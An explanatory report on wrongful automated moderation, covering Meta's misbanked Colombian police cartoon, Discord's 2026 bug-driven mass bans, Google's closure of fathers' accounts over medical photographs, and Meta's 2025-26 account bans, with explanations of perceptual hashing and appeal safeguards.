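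In late 2025 the Oversight Board was unsure whether the notice still existed. Its case *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerned a comment that software had removed for using "tugeges", a word for supporters of a Kenyan politician that Meta then listed as an ethnic slur. A moderator upheld the removal on appeal. The Board found that both decisions followed Meta's guidance but that the word should not have been on the list. It asked Meta for a comparable notice for hateful conduct "if this intervention is no longer in effect", and described Meta's information on how well such measures work as tentative. In February 2026 Meta agreed to implement the recommendation in full, and in June it listed the work as in progress.

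### The rule today

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* still protects private adults from negative character claims if they report the claims. Its introduction now states that "context and intent matter", but the allowance there is for people who condemn bullying or draw attention to it.

Since the Board quoted the rule in 2021, Meta has added one exception to the existing one for criminal allegations. The rule now also exempts business reviews, so a customer can call a builder incompetent. Meta can evidently allow for some kinds of context without asking reviewers for an open-ended judgment. It has not written a similar exception for political arguments, so the published rule would still support removing the "cowardly bot" comment if the Critic reported it today.

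## Image matching: the Colombian police cartoon and the Discord bans of 2026

Moderators read the "cowardly bot" comment before Meta removed it. A matching system can remove a post that nobody has read, because it applies an earlier decision about a copy. This saves a lot of work when the earlier decision was right. But in 2022, one mistaken entry in a Meta matching bank caused the removal of many copies of a cartoon about the Colombian police. In 2026, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, banned thousands of people after its matching system mistook harmless images for prohibited ones. In both cases, staff recognised most or all of the mistakes they looked at, but the harm continued.

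### From picture to penalty

A matching system first computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the uploaded image. *Briefly*, Global Child Exploitation Policy's guide to child-safety measures for platforms, describes both perceptual hashes, which can still match an edited copy, and cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files. Changing a single pixel is therefore enough to avoid a cryptographic match.

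PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes a typical perceptual method, using an explanation by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into squares. It then gives each square a value based on whether it is brighter or darker than its neighbours.

Next, the system counts the positions at which the new fingerprint differs from each one in the bank. It declares a match if

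number of differing positions ≤ tolerance.

Here is an invented example with 16 digits:

| Image | Fingerprint | Differences from the banked image |
|---|---|---|
| Banked image | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 0 |
| Blurry copy | 1011 0110 1100 0101 | 1 |
| Unrelated holiday photo | 0110 1001 0101 1100 | 10 |

With a tolerance of 2, the system catches the blurry copy and ignores the holiday photo. With a tolerance of 10, it catches both.

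The risk of an accidental match also grows with the size of the bank. Suppose that fingerprints have 64 digits and that unrelated images produce them at random, like coin tosses:

| Tolerance | Chance of matching one banked image | Chance of matching any of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

Hash banks of this size exist. According to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), the main US database of known abuse images held more than 6.3 million hashes. Longer fingerprints make accidental matches rarer than the table shows, but real images are not random, and many reduce to similar patterns of light and dark.

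Finally, the system applies whatever action the platform has attached to the bank. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains the options at Meta, which calls its system the Media Matching Service. Meta can set up a bank so that the system deletes every match, adds a warning screen, or ignores matches because the images are harmless. It can check images as users upload them or search posts already on the platform.

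### What a fingerprint leaves out

The software computes the fingerprint from the pixels alone, so the caption, the account and the conversation cannot affect it. Words printed inside the image affect it only as patches of light and dark. If a recruiter for an armed group and a history teacher post the same propaganda poster, both posts get the same fingerprint.

Banking an image can also discard context that the reviewer had. She might remove the first copy of a photograph because its caption praised a massacre. If she then banks the photograph, the system will also remove copies whose captions mourn the victims, because it compares only the images.

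Missing context matters less for images that no caption could excuse. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, credits hash matching with the vast majority of the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that companies identify and report. Banks can also help people whose faces appear in fake sexual images. The Oversight Board found that Meta had not added one such image, which resembled an Indian public figure, to a bank until the Board asked about it. When an image isn't in a bank, victims may have to find and report every copy themselves.

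Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* points out that image matching is one part of a larger system, in which a later step may correct an earlier mistake. But if a bank deletes matches automatically, that correction comes only after the removal.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating and kicking a bloodied figure on the ground. The text included "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke no rule, and Meta's policy on graphic violence does not cover cartoons.

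A reviewer nevertheless added the image to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image went into this type of bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Two people who see the same crest and beating may well misread them in the same way, so a second reviewer is not an independent check.

In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon in a comment, Meta's system matched and removed it. The comment had been viewed three times and had no reactions or reports, so a human reviewer would probably never have come across it, but an automated search of old posts finds obscure copies as easily as popular ones.

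The user appealed, but Meta kept the comment down, this time under its rule on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong. It restored the comment about a month after removing it, once the Board had selected the case.

The first mistake was mainly a misreading, because the officers, the victim and the mocking text were all in the picture. Knowing about the protests would have made the cartoon's point clearer, but a reviewer could see that it criticised the police without the original thread. When later copies were removed, nobody reassessed the cartoon until somebody appealed.

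### How one entry keeps removing posts

If a reviewer wrongly removes a single post, she makes one mistake. If she wrongly banks an image, the damage depends on how many copies exist and how long the entry stays:

wrongful removals = existing copies found + new copies per day × days in the bank.

Suppose that 2,000 copies are already on the platform and users add 50 a day. After 30 days, the entry will have removed 3,500 posts. If the platform deletes the entry after two days, the total will be 2,100. Most of the removals in this example come from the first search, so the platform also has to restore the removed posts.

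Meta told the Oversight Board how many times it had removed the cartoon but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board did report 215 appeals, of which 210 succeeded. On Facebook in the EU in early 2025, users complained about fewer than one removal in ten. At that rate, 215 appeals would imply more than 2,000 removals, though Colombian users in 2022 may have appealed more or less often.

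A bank shared between companies could spread a mistake even further. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, thought the cartoon was probably in an in-house Meta database, but could not tell whether Meta's bank also included hashes from the database that companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (CDT, 2022).

### Why 210 successful appeals did not empty the bank

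Restoring a post on appeal does not delete the bank entry for its image unless the platform has linked the two. A user could win her appeal over the cartoon while the system still removed other users' copies.

One of Meta's alert systems checked for banked images with many successful appeals, and another checked for images that were going viral. Both were active for this bank. Around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's comment, the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers.

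A month later, nobody had reviewed the cartoon and removed it from the image-matching bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image. Engineers can see a spike in successful appeals but may lack the authority to decide whether a cartoon supports a criminal group. Meta said some delay was normal but did not indicate to the Board when it would have dealt with the alert.

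After the Board took the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the strikes and feature limits that resulted from them, including for users who had never appealed. This shows that Meta could trace the effects of the entry once it decided to.

### The Board's recommendations and Meta's reply

The Board made three recommendations in September 2022. Meta's replies, on a page it last updated in June 2023, were as follows:

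| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Reassess banked content with high rates of appeal and successful appeal | Agreed in part, with gradual adoption across banks |
| Limit the time between flagging an entry for re-review and removing it if it is harmless | Promised standards for each bank, but no universal limit |
| Publish error rates for wrongly banked content, broken down by rule | Would not publish them in this form and planned no further updates |

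On the first recommendation, Meta said that most banks already had automated alerts for unusual appeal rates. It said more teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers can then look again and move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which stops the mistake from recurring.

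For the cartoon, a circuit breaker would have mattered more than another alert because it pauses removals before anyone responds, while an alert leaves the entry active until somebody does. But people who share real terrorist propaganda can appeal too, and if a few careless reviewers side with them, the pause would let more copies through.

Meta said that its banks serve different purposes and have no single team in charge, so one deadline would not suit them all. For some established banks, Meta already identified content with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours. This is a reasonable argument for different deadlines, but it doesn't explain why an alert on this bank went unanswered for a month.

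Meta's objection to publishing error rates is weaker. The Board had asked for figures by rule, partly because Meta did not measure the accuracy of matching under each rule. Meta instead objected to figures for individual banks, arguing that they could confuse people because later steps may catch a bank's errors. With the cartoon, those later steps included an appeal that Meta wrongly rejected and an alert that led to no correction for a month.

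### What Discord said about its bans

Discord's 2023 article describes two ways of finding abuse images. One is PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that uses perceptual hashing to compare images with known material. The other is a machine-learning model that estimates how similar two images are and can also find abuse images that are not in any database. Staff review anything that is not an exact PhotoDNA match. If they confirm that an image is abusive, Discord bans the user and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, which works with the police.

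In early July 2026, users complained that Discord had banned them over pictures of chessboards, spreadsheets and inventories from the game Minecraft. Discord replied in a thread on X. A forum user, donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, copied out the statement, which gives this sequence:

1. The system flags an image because it resembles known harmful material.
2. Discord is supposed to pause the user's uploads while a member of staff reviews the flag.
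3. Because of a bug, Discord banned the account instead.
4. Staff reviewed the flagged accounts and cleared them.
5. The same bug stopped the ban from lifting automatically, so it stayed in place.

Several accounts of the incident leave out step 4. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) both report that the fault bypassed human review. Discord says the review did take place and reached the right answer, though the bans came before it, contrary to Discord's policy of reviewing flags before taking action. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) matches Discord's account, describing a bug that turned upload restrictions into bans and kept cleared accounts closed.

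The remedy depends on where the failure occurred. If the bug had skipped the reviewers, Discord would need to make sure that flags reached them. If reviewers cleared the accounts and the bans remained, adding reviewers or informing them better would not have helped. In *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer who thought a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, and by Discord's account no reviewer did.

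Missing context was not the problem either. Anyone who opens a picture of a chessboard can see what it is without reading the conversation.

Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its statement, and another 200 over the weekend that followed. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes slightly different figures from Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy: about 200 users over the weekend and about 8,000 more since May. The total was therefore between about 8,200 and 8,400.

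Both said that everyone affected had been unbanned, but some users disagreed. Windows Central mentions a community note on Discord's post that disputed the claim, and LevelUp found commenters who were still locked out. Some of them may have lost their accounts for unrelated reasons, since Discord's promise covered only bans caused by this bug.

Discord did not say whether it had reported any of these users to the authorities. Under its 2023 procedure, it reports users after staff confirm a match, so it should not have reported anyone whom staff cleared.

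### Grid patterns and "AI"

The theory that Discord's AI moderation treated any square grid as malicious came from users, including one who posts as tallcowyt, according to Windows Central. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) mentions a user who said that Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account.

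Vishnevskiy confirmed part of the theory, saying that the roughly 200 weekend bans involved "grid-like images" but the other 8,000 or so involved "other benign images". Grids therefore account for about 2% of the bans, although PetaPixel's headline attributes all of them to grids. LevelUp notes that Discord did not disclose exactly what triggered the false matches.

The claim that *any* grid led to a ban is hard to believe. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, many of them gamers, and they surely posted far more than 200 grids that weekend. More likely, certain grids closely resembled an entry in the bank. Perceptual hashing could produce this result because it reduces an image to a coarse pattern of light and dark squares, which is what a chessboard looks like already. Either a bad entry in the bank or too loose a tolerance could have caused the sudden wave. LevelUp also repeats,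 as speculation, a suggestion that the system had learned to associate grids with attempts to disguise illegal images.

It is also unclear whether "AI" caused the false matches. Dellinger observes that Discord and Vishnevskiy avoided the term, while many angry users used it. Discord's phrase "similarity matching" could describe PhotoDNA or the machine-learning model. Either would explain only why the system flagged the images. Discord says an ordinary software bug turned those flags into bans and kept the bans in place.

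### What would have exposed the mistakes sooner

The two cases began differently, but in each of them a correct human decision failed to reach the record that was doing the damage.

| | Colombian cartoon | Discord bans |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | A reviewer banked a harmless image | Software matched harmless images to harmful ones |
| How it spread | The bank removed every copy it found | A bug turned false matches into bans |
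| Correct human decisions | 210 successful appeals | Staff cleared the accounts |
| What stayed in place | The bank entry | The bans |

To catch the error with the cartoon, Meta needed to count successful appeals for each banked image. Restorations on Facebook in the EU in early 2025 amounted to 35% of appeals. If appeals against a correct bank entry succeeded at that rate and were independent of each other, ten in a row would succeed about once in 36,000 tries. Ten straight successes over the same image would therefore have been strong evidence of a bad entry, long before the 210th successful appeal.

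Meta's alert did go off, so the company also needed to track the response. A list of unanswered alerts, sorted by age and assigned to named people, would have shown that the cartoon was still waiting. Meta could have found the problem even earlier by having someone check a sample of the first posts the new entry removed, instead of waiting for users to appeal.

Counting successful appeals would have revealed Discord's bug more slowly, because it depends on banned users writing in and getting an answer. TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation* reports an earlier wave of false child-safety bans, which users linked to an announcement for the game Marvel Rivals. Discord lifted the bans of people who contacted support and explained the connection, which users who didn't know about it could not have done.

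The bug would also have been hard to spot from the total number of bans. If it began on 1 May, it closed roughly 130 accounts a day on a service with over 200 million users. The weekend bans stood out because the victims had posted similar pictures and could compare their cases in public.

Discord could instead have searched daily for accounts that staff had cleared but that remained banned, and for accounts that the matching system had banned before a reviewer made a decision. Neither should ever occur, so the search could have exposed the bug with the first case in May. Discord could also have grouped its reviewers' decisions by the stored image that triggered each flag. If staff kept clearing chessboards and inventories that matched the same stored image, the grouped decisions would have shown that this image was causing false matches, even if no one had yet noticed the bans.

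## Google and the medical photographs: a reviewer who could not see the purpose

A close-up of a toddler's genitals is hard to judge because a worried parent and an abuser could take almost the same photograph. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that Google had closed the accounts of two fathers over photographs they took for their sons' doctors. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes her reporting that software flagged the images and human moderators then judged that they broke Google's rules. The police cleared both men, but Google would not restore their accounts.

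### From the photographs to a police letter

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The Times called Mark, noticed that his toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* gives this sequence:

1. Mark took photographs on his Android phone to document the swelling.
2. Because of the pandemic, his wife booked an emergency video consultation for the next morning. A nurse asked for photographs before the call, so Mark's wife texted his to her own phone and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system.
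3. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.
4. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal.
5. Mark appealed, and Google rejected the appeal.
6. Google also reported the images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which alerted the police.
7. Ten months later, the San Francisco police informed Mark by letter that they had investigated him.

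Accounts differ on what prompted the scan. TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images* attributes it to the phone's automatic backup to Google Photos. Techdirt's *Horrifying* attributes it to the text message, which Google counted as an "affirmative action" by the user. If a backup is enough to prompt a scan, Google can flag a parent who hasn't shown the picture to anyone.

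The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* overstates how long the police suspected Mark. Ten months passed before he heard about the investigation, but the police search took place within a week of the photographs, and the case was already closed when he called. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, had concluded that "no crime occurred". Hillard had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked because Google, which provided both, had shut them off along with the account.

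Mark appealed again and included the police report. Google denied the appeal and later deleted the account permanently. He lost his emails, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. Without his old phone number, he could not receive the security codes for accounts at other companies.

The second father, Cassio, lived in Houston. A paediatrician had asked him for photographs to diagnose his son's infection. His phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's messaging service. Google disabled his email address while the couple were buying a house. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, says Google accused the two men within a day of each other. EFF thinks this may be a coincidence or a sign that something was going wrong in the software or the human review at the time.

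### Known images and new ones

About 90% of the imagery Google reports matches pictures that someone has already judged to be abuse, according to *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022). Susan Jasper ran Google's trust and safety operations.

When a father takes a new photograph, Google has no earlier judgement of it to rely on. Google looks for new abuse images with a classifier that flags pictures resembling confirmed abuse, and a specialist checks each flagged picture before Google reports it. Jasper wrote that the software is designed to ignore innocent pictures, such as a child in the bath. Medical close-ups are harder to distinguish from abuse images because they show the same things and lack the bathtub or garden that marks an ordinary family snapshot.

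TechSpot names the matching tool PhotoDNA as one of the systems that flagged Mark's photographs. This is unlikely, since no database could have contained them. Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google* reports that machine learning flagged the photographs and that a person confirmed the finding.

Under US law, guilt depends partly on what the accused knew. The technology business newsletter Stratechery cites the Supreme Court's 1982 ruling in *New York v. Ferber*, which requires some element of "scienter", or knowledge of the nature of one's act. Kate Klonick, a law professor quoted by Gizmodo, said the intentions of the person taking a photo are "invisible" in it. Hill saw Mark's pictures and found the decision to flag them understandable.

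Matching known images does not reveal why someone shared them either. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported over abuse images, which found that 75% had shared them without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. Sharing a known abuse image still harms the child in it, whatever the sender intended. But a medical photograph harms nobody if it stays between the parents and the doctor, so a reviewer who mistakes its purpose can treat ordinary care as a crime.

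A reviewer's mistake can also spread to other services. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains that the company adds newly confirmed images to its set of fingerprints. Google also shares millions of fingerprints with other companies through NCMEC. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed a medical photograph, another service could flag the same picture as known abuse when the parents uploaded it. Google has checks on the quality of its set, and it is unknown whether the fathers' photographs were ever added.

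### What Google's reviewers looked for

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, gave two reasons for standing by the decision on Mark. Reviewers had seen no rash or redness in his photographs. A further search of his account had turned up a video from six months earlier that showed a child lying in bed with an unclothed woman.

Google told Gizmodo that its team "consults with pediatricians" to recognise when users may be seeking medical advice. TechSpot reported that paediatricians train the reviewers to look for signs such as rashes, but that no medical expert is consulted on individual cases. The reviewers therefore had to judge a child's condition from a photograph, without knowing the symptoms.

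The lack of a rash was weak evidence against Mark, because his son's symptom was swelling. A stranger may not notice swelling, and some painful conditions leave no visible sign. A doctor can ask where it hurts and for how long, but the reviewers had only the pictures.

Mark could not remember the video, and he couldn't watch it to explain it because Google had closed the account that held the file. He guessed that he had filmed his wife and son in bed one morning, and said they would have avoided all this "if only we slept with pajamas on".

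### The evidence outside the picture

Most of the evidence of Mark's purpose existed within hours of the photographs. Google held only part of it.

| Evidence | Did Google have it? |
|---|---|
| The photographs and the time of upload | Yes |
| The texts that Mark's wife sent from his phone | Unclear |
| The nurse's request and the upload to the clinic | Not from the clinic, which kept its own records |
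| The diagnosis and prescription | Same as above |
| Mark's explanation | Yes, after his first appeal |
| The police finding | Yes, after his later appeal |
| Searches, location history and other photographs | Yes |

The clinic's records would have been the most persuasive evidence, because someone other than the accused had written them. Google could not open them, but it could have asked Mark to supply them.

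Hill reported that the police had access to everything Google held on Mark, and they also served a warrant on his internet provider. Hillard seems to have reached his conclusion from these records alone, without managing to speak to Mark.

The first review looks like context loss, because the reviewer could not see why the photographs had been taken, and knowing the reason would probably have changed the decision. By the last appeal, Google had both Mark's explanation and the police finding but did not accept them, and a better review tool would not have solved that problem.

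Whether the closure was also wrongful enforcement depends on Google's own rules. Google says it follows US law in defining abuse material, and the police had found no crime. This is strong evidence that the closure was wrong, though Google disagreed.

### The privacy cost of looking further

To find out why Mark took the photographs, a reviewer would have to read his family's messages or look through his other files. EFF reports that, besides the flagged image, Google employees examined his whole collection of photographs of family and friends, who had no say in this.

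Such a search can also make an innocent person look worse. If each innocent item has a small chance p of seeming suspicious to a stranger, the chance of finding at least one among n items is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one family photograph in 10,000 looks suspicious out of context. An account with 20,000 photographs would then have about an 86% chance of containing at least one. A single awkward video in a large archive therefore proves little, and a reviewer who treats it as confirmation will end up suspecting most families with enough pictures.

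A narrower search would be less invasive. A reviewer who opened only the messages from the day of the photographs could look for a mention of the doctor without seeing anything from last year's holiday. She would still be reading private conversations about a child's health, and she might miss a video or message from another day that exposes a real abuser.

EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, objects in *Does Google accuse you of child abuse?* that sending the pictures to an independent body would expose intimate photographs of children to even more strangers. EFF prefers end-to-end encryption, which prevents Google from reading the files. That would have protected both fathers, but it would also hide new abuse images from Google's classifier.

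### When a review leads to the police

Google's reports to NCMEC can include the image, contextual data and details that identify the user or the child. NCMEC assesses the reports and may pass them to the police, who need a warrant or another valid legal process to get more information from Google.

Google reported both fathers without telling them, so neither could explain himself first, and a successful appeal would not have stopped the police investigation. Police investigating Mark obtained his search history, messages and location history. EFF warns that a police search like this could turn up evidence of an unrelated offence, such as drug use, and that a false report could be far more dangerous for a family in a country with corrupt police.

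Human review may also affect what police can do without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's matching system had automatically reported a user's files, and an officer opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court found the search unconstitutional, according to *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group.

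Prosecutors had argued that the officer only repeated Google's earlier search. As EPIC explains in its brief, earlier case law allows this if the police are virtually certain to learn nothing new, so it mattered whether a Google employee had viewed those files. Google's staff did view the fathers' photographs, so under that reasoning the police may not have needed a warrant to open them, although San Francisco officers did obtain warrants for the rest of Mark's account. A careless human review could therefore do more harm than no review, because it could remove a warrant requirement that would have applied to an automatic report.

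False reports also take up investigators' time. Meta has mistakenly closed Instagram accounts over child exploitation, and an investigator testified at a New Mexico trial involving the company that AI-generated reports were flooding her field with false claims, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*.

### The case for keeping the account closed

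The strongest reason to search for new images is that the abuse may still be going on. Much of the known material has circulated for years, whereas a new photograph can lead the police to a child who is in danger now. Stratechery reports that NCMEC alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. The two fathers' sons were presumably among them, so the figure is an unreliable measure of children in danger, but a system that found even a small fraction of that many children in danger would have done a great deal of good.

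US law also limits Google's choices. Techdirt notes that companies must report the abuse material they find and face stiff penalties if they don't. A reviewer who suspects abuse cannot simply give the parent the benefit of the doubt. The police can interview people and obtain medical records, so there is a good argument for letting them determine why a photo was taken.

Google also risks believing a lie, because parents can be abusers and any abuser can claim that a picture was for the doctor. Even a real appointment does not prove that every photograph was for medical use. If Google restores an abuser's account, it may return the images and the means of sharing them.

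An example with invented numbers shows how much each piece of evidence should change a careful reviewer's judgment. Suppose Google flags 10,000 new close-ups, 1,000 of them medical and 9,000 abusive. A rash is visible in 60% of the medical pictures and none of the abusive ones. A matching doctor's appointment exists for 90% of the medical pictures and 1% of the abusive ones. The police clear 95% of the innocent parents and mistakenly clear 2% of the abusers.

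| Cases that remain after each step | Medical | Abusive | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged close-ups | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| No visible rash | 400 | 9,000 | 96% |
| Matching appointment | 360 | 90 | 20% |
| Police found no crime | 342 | about 2 | about 0.5% |

The appointment changes the picture far more than the missing rash does. But it still leaves one abuser in every five cases, and Google could reasonably refuse to restore accounts on those odds. If it considers restoring an abuser's account 100 times worse than keeping an innocent parent's account closed, it should restore an account only when

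100 × P(abuse) < 1 − P(abuse),

which means when the probability of abuse is below about 1%. In the example, the police finding brings it below that line. If the police wrongly cleared 10% of abusers instead of 2%, the abusive share would be about 2.6% and Google would still refuse. Much therefore depends on how far Google trusts the police. It has not explained publicly why Hillard's finding was insufficient.

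Techdirt suggests another motive, which explains Google's caution but does not justify it. The press regularly attacks technology companies for missing abuse, so Google would face outrage if it restored an account and the owner turned out to be guilty. A wrongly accused father is less likely to complain in public, because doing so would attach his name to the accusation.

The case for reporting is stronger than the case for permanent closure. The duty to report did not require Google to delete Mark's emails, and it had no bearing on his appeal after the police had finished their investigation. Stratechery accepts that scanning involves difficult trade-offs but considers Google "unquestionably wrong" to have kept these accounts closed. Google could also have returned Mark's contacts and ordinary correspondence without reopening his account.

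Google describes its false positive rate as extremely low but did not publish the actual rate. In the first half of 2022 it suspended about 270,000 accounts over abuse material, Jasper reported. If one in 1,000 of those suspensions was a mistake, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts.

### Appeals since 2022

Two months after Hill's article, Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process that would accept more context, including documents from independent professionals or the police. A parent could then submit a doctor's letter, although Mark had already tried a police report without success.

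When Hill returned to the subject in December 2022, Google had restored the account of a mother in Colorado, four months after closing it and only after The Times raised her case. Pixel Envy points out that Google should have deleted her data long before then under its stated schedule. The two fathers never recovered their accounts, though Hill later told Pixel Envy that one had retrieved some of his data from the copy Google gave the police.

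Google's policy change log shows that it replaced "Request Review" with "Start Appeal" in November 2022. In June 2023, Google added information about further ways to resolve a case and about a maximum number of appeals for some violations.

Google's policy in June 2026 still combines software with human confirmation, and a person reviews every newly identified abuse image before Google acts on it. Google may then examine surrounding content and account data to choose a proportionate response, which can be a warning, the loss of some services or a disabled account. Google promises to consider "context and nuance", but its policy contains no specific exception for medical photographs and does not explain how much weight a police clearance carries.

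In child abuse cases, Google lets users appeal twice and add information the second time. It closes any later appeal without deciding it, and perhaps without reading it. A parent in Mark's position who used both appeals in the first week would have none left when the police letter arrived ten months later. If he waited for the letter, he would be without his account until then, and he might not know that an investigation existed.

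Under the policy, a user who appeals agrees to let Google review the account's data. An innocent parent must therefore accept a search of the family's files to have a chance of getting them back, and may not be able to save a copy first. Google's *Your account is disabled* lists child sexual abuse among the violations for which the company may refuse a download.

After its security software wrongly suspended a developer's account, Google promised to let more users restore access with a code sent by text message, according to NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*. This addresses a different kind of mistake from the one in Mark's case, because a code can confirm that the right person controls an account but not why that person photographed a child. Mark had also lost the phone number that would have received the code.

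## Meta account bans, 2025 and 2026: penalties and appeals without a full view

Google closed the two fathers' accounts over medical photographs. Meta can also close an account over a single item, and since mid-2025 users in many countries have complained that it did so by mistake. Meta has admitted a few of these errors. Outsiders can't check most of the other complaints, because Meta often didn't tell the users which post or rule led to the ban.

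### Two routes to a closed account

Meta closes accounts that collect too many strikes, but it can also close an account for a single grave violation. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent closure, calls this second route "one and done." Meta told the Board that the route covers child sexual exploitation, severe safety risks, and illicit activity involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation. The company assesses these cases individually, outside the strike system.

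Strikes work more slowly. Meta does not record a strike for every post it removes. For most violations, it records none if the post is more than 90 days old, and for more severe violations the limit is four years. Standard and severe strikes have separate thresholds for closing an account. Under Meta's *Account Integrity* policy, users should get a chance to learn the rules "whenever possible" before they lose an account.

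Users can't easily work out how close they are to that point. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, an account with five strikes may face a 30-day restriction or removal, but in Facebook's published list of penalties, the 30-day restriction starts at ten strikes. The Board called the two explanations contradictory.

The ladder doesn't apply to Instagram, and Meta doesn't explain on the same page what happens there instead. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut, complained about this omission from Meta's Transparency Center. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from livestreaming, which requires more than 1,000 followers. A user with 300 followers may therefore go from warnings to permanent closure without noticing any penalty in between.

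### How a misread post counts towards closure

A misread joke usually does less damage by itself than a family video mistaken for child exploitation, but its strike still counts towards closure.

Suppose Meta closed accounts at ten strikes, an invented threshold. A woman has nine strikes, six of them deserved and three for jokes that reviewers misjudged because they hadn't read the thread. She then posts a genuine insult and gets her tenth. A reviewer who checks only the insult will rightly confirm the strike, but the closure is wrong because she should have seven strikes. To find the mistake, somebody would have to reopen the decisions on the three jokes.

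Reviewers may not look at an account's older posts. When users report an account, Meta assesses its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. The Board does not specify in its decision whether the strike history includes the removed posts or the conversations around them. If the history lists only dates and rules, reviewers cannot use it to tell a wrong strike from a deserved one.

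A low average error rate doesn't protect everyone equally either. If an account publishes n posts a year and Meta wrongly removes a share p of them, the owner can expect λ = n × p wrongful removals. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least five is roughly

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

Meta puts its mistakes at less than 0.1% of all content. Suppose that two people write 1,000 posts each, that every wrongful removal brings a strike and that neither of them appeals:

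| Account | Posts wrongly removed | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 0.1% | 1 | about 1 in 270 |
| Political satire | 1% | 10 | about 97% |

The satirist would probably reach five strikes without breaking a rule. He would barely affect the average if most users posted holiday photos.

### What users reported from mid-2025

In June 2025, Facebook groups for parents, birdwatchers and gamers received violation notices. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged "a technical error that impacted some Facebook Groups", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog essay based on press reports. His statement did not cover the individual accounts that users said they were losing at the same time. A petition against the closures had 25,500 signatures by early July. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended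 Meta accounts* (2026), which carries a report by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, cites nearly 67,000 signatures on a global petition. These signatures indicate anger, but they don't show how many bans were wrongful, since people can sign out of sympathy.

Many users said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* quotes a gym owner in Pennsylvania who called the charge "completely untrue". George Dixon, an IT analyst in New Jersey, wondered whether the police would come to his door. His fear was reasonable, because Meta warns users that it reports child exploitation to the same US clearinghouse that received Google's reports on the two fathers.

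Meta accused others of human exploitation. In May 2026 it suspended Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in New Zealand, and told him that it didn't allow people to "exploit others for profit". He had advertised for a paid babysitter earlier that day and thinks this was the reason. A classifier could plausibly mistake an ad that mentions a child and money for trafficking, but Meta has not confirmed his theory.

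Midnight Mascs, a burlesque group in Florida, lost its Instagram account over "illegal adoption", "prostitution" and "human sex trafficking", according to *Orlando LGBTQ+ businesses say Instagram accounts were wrongly removed* (Watermark Out News, 2026). McDowall's notice also mentioned sex trafficking and illegal adoption, as examples of what the rule prohibits. The burlesque group may have received a similar standard list. If so, the wording is little evidence of what Meta thought the group had done.

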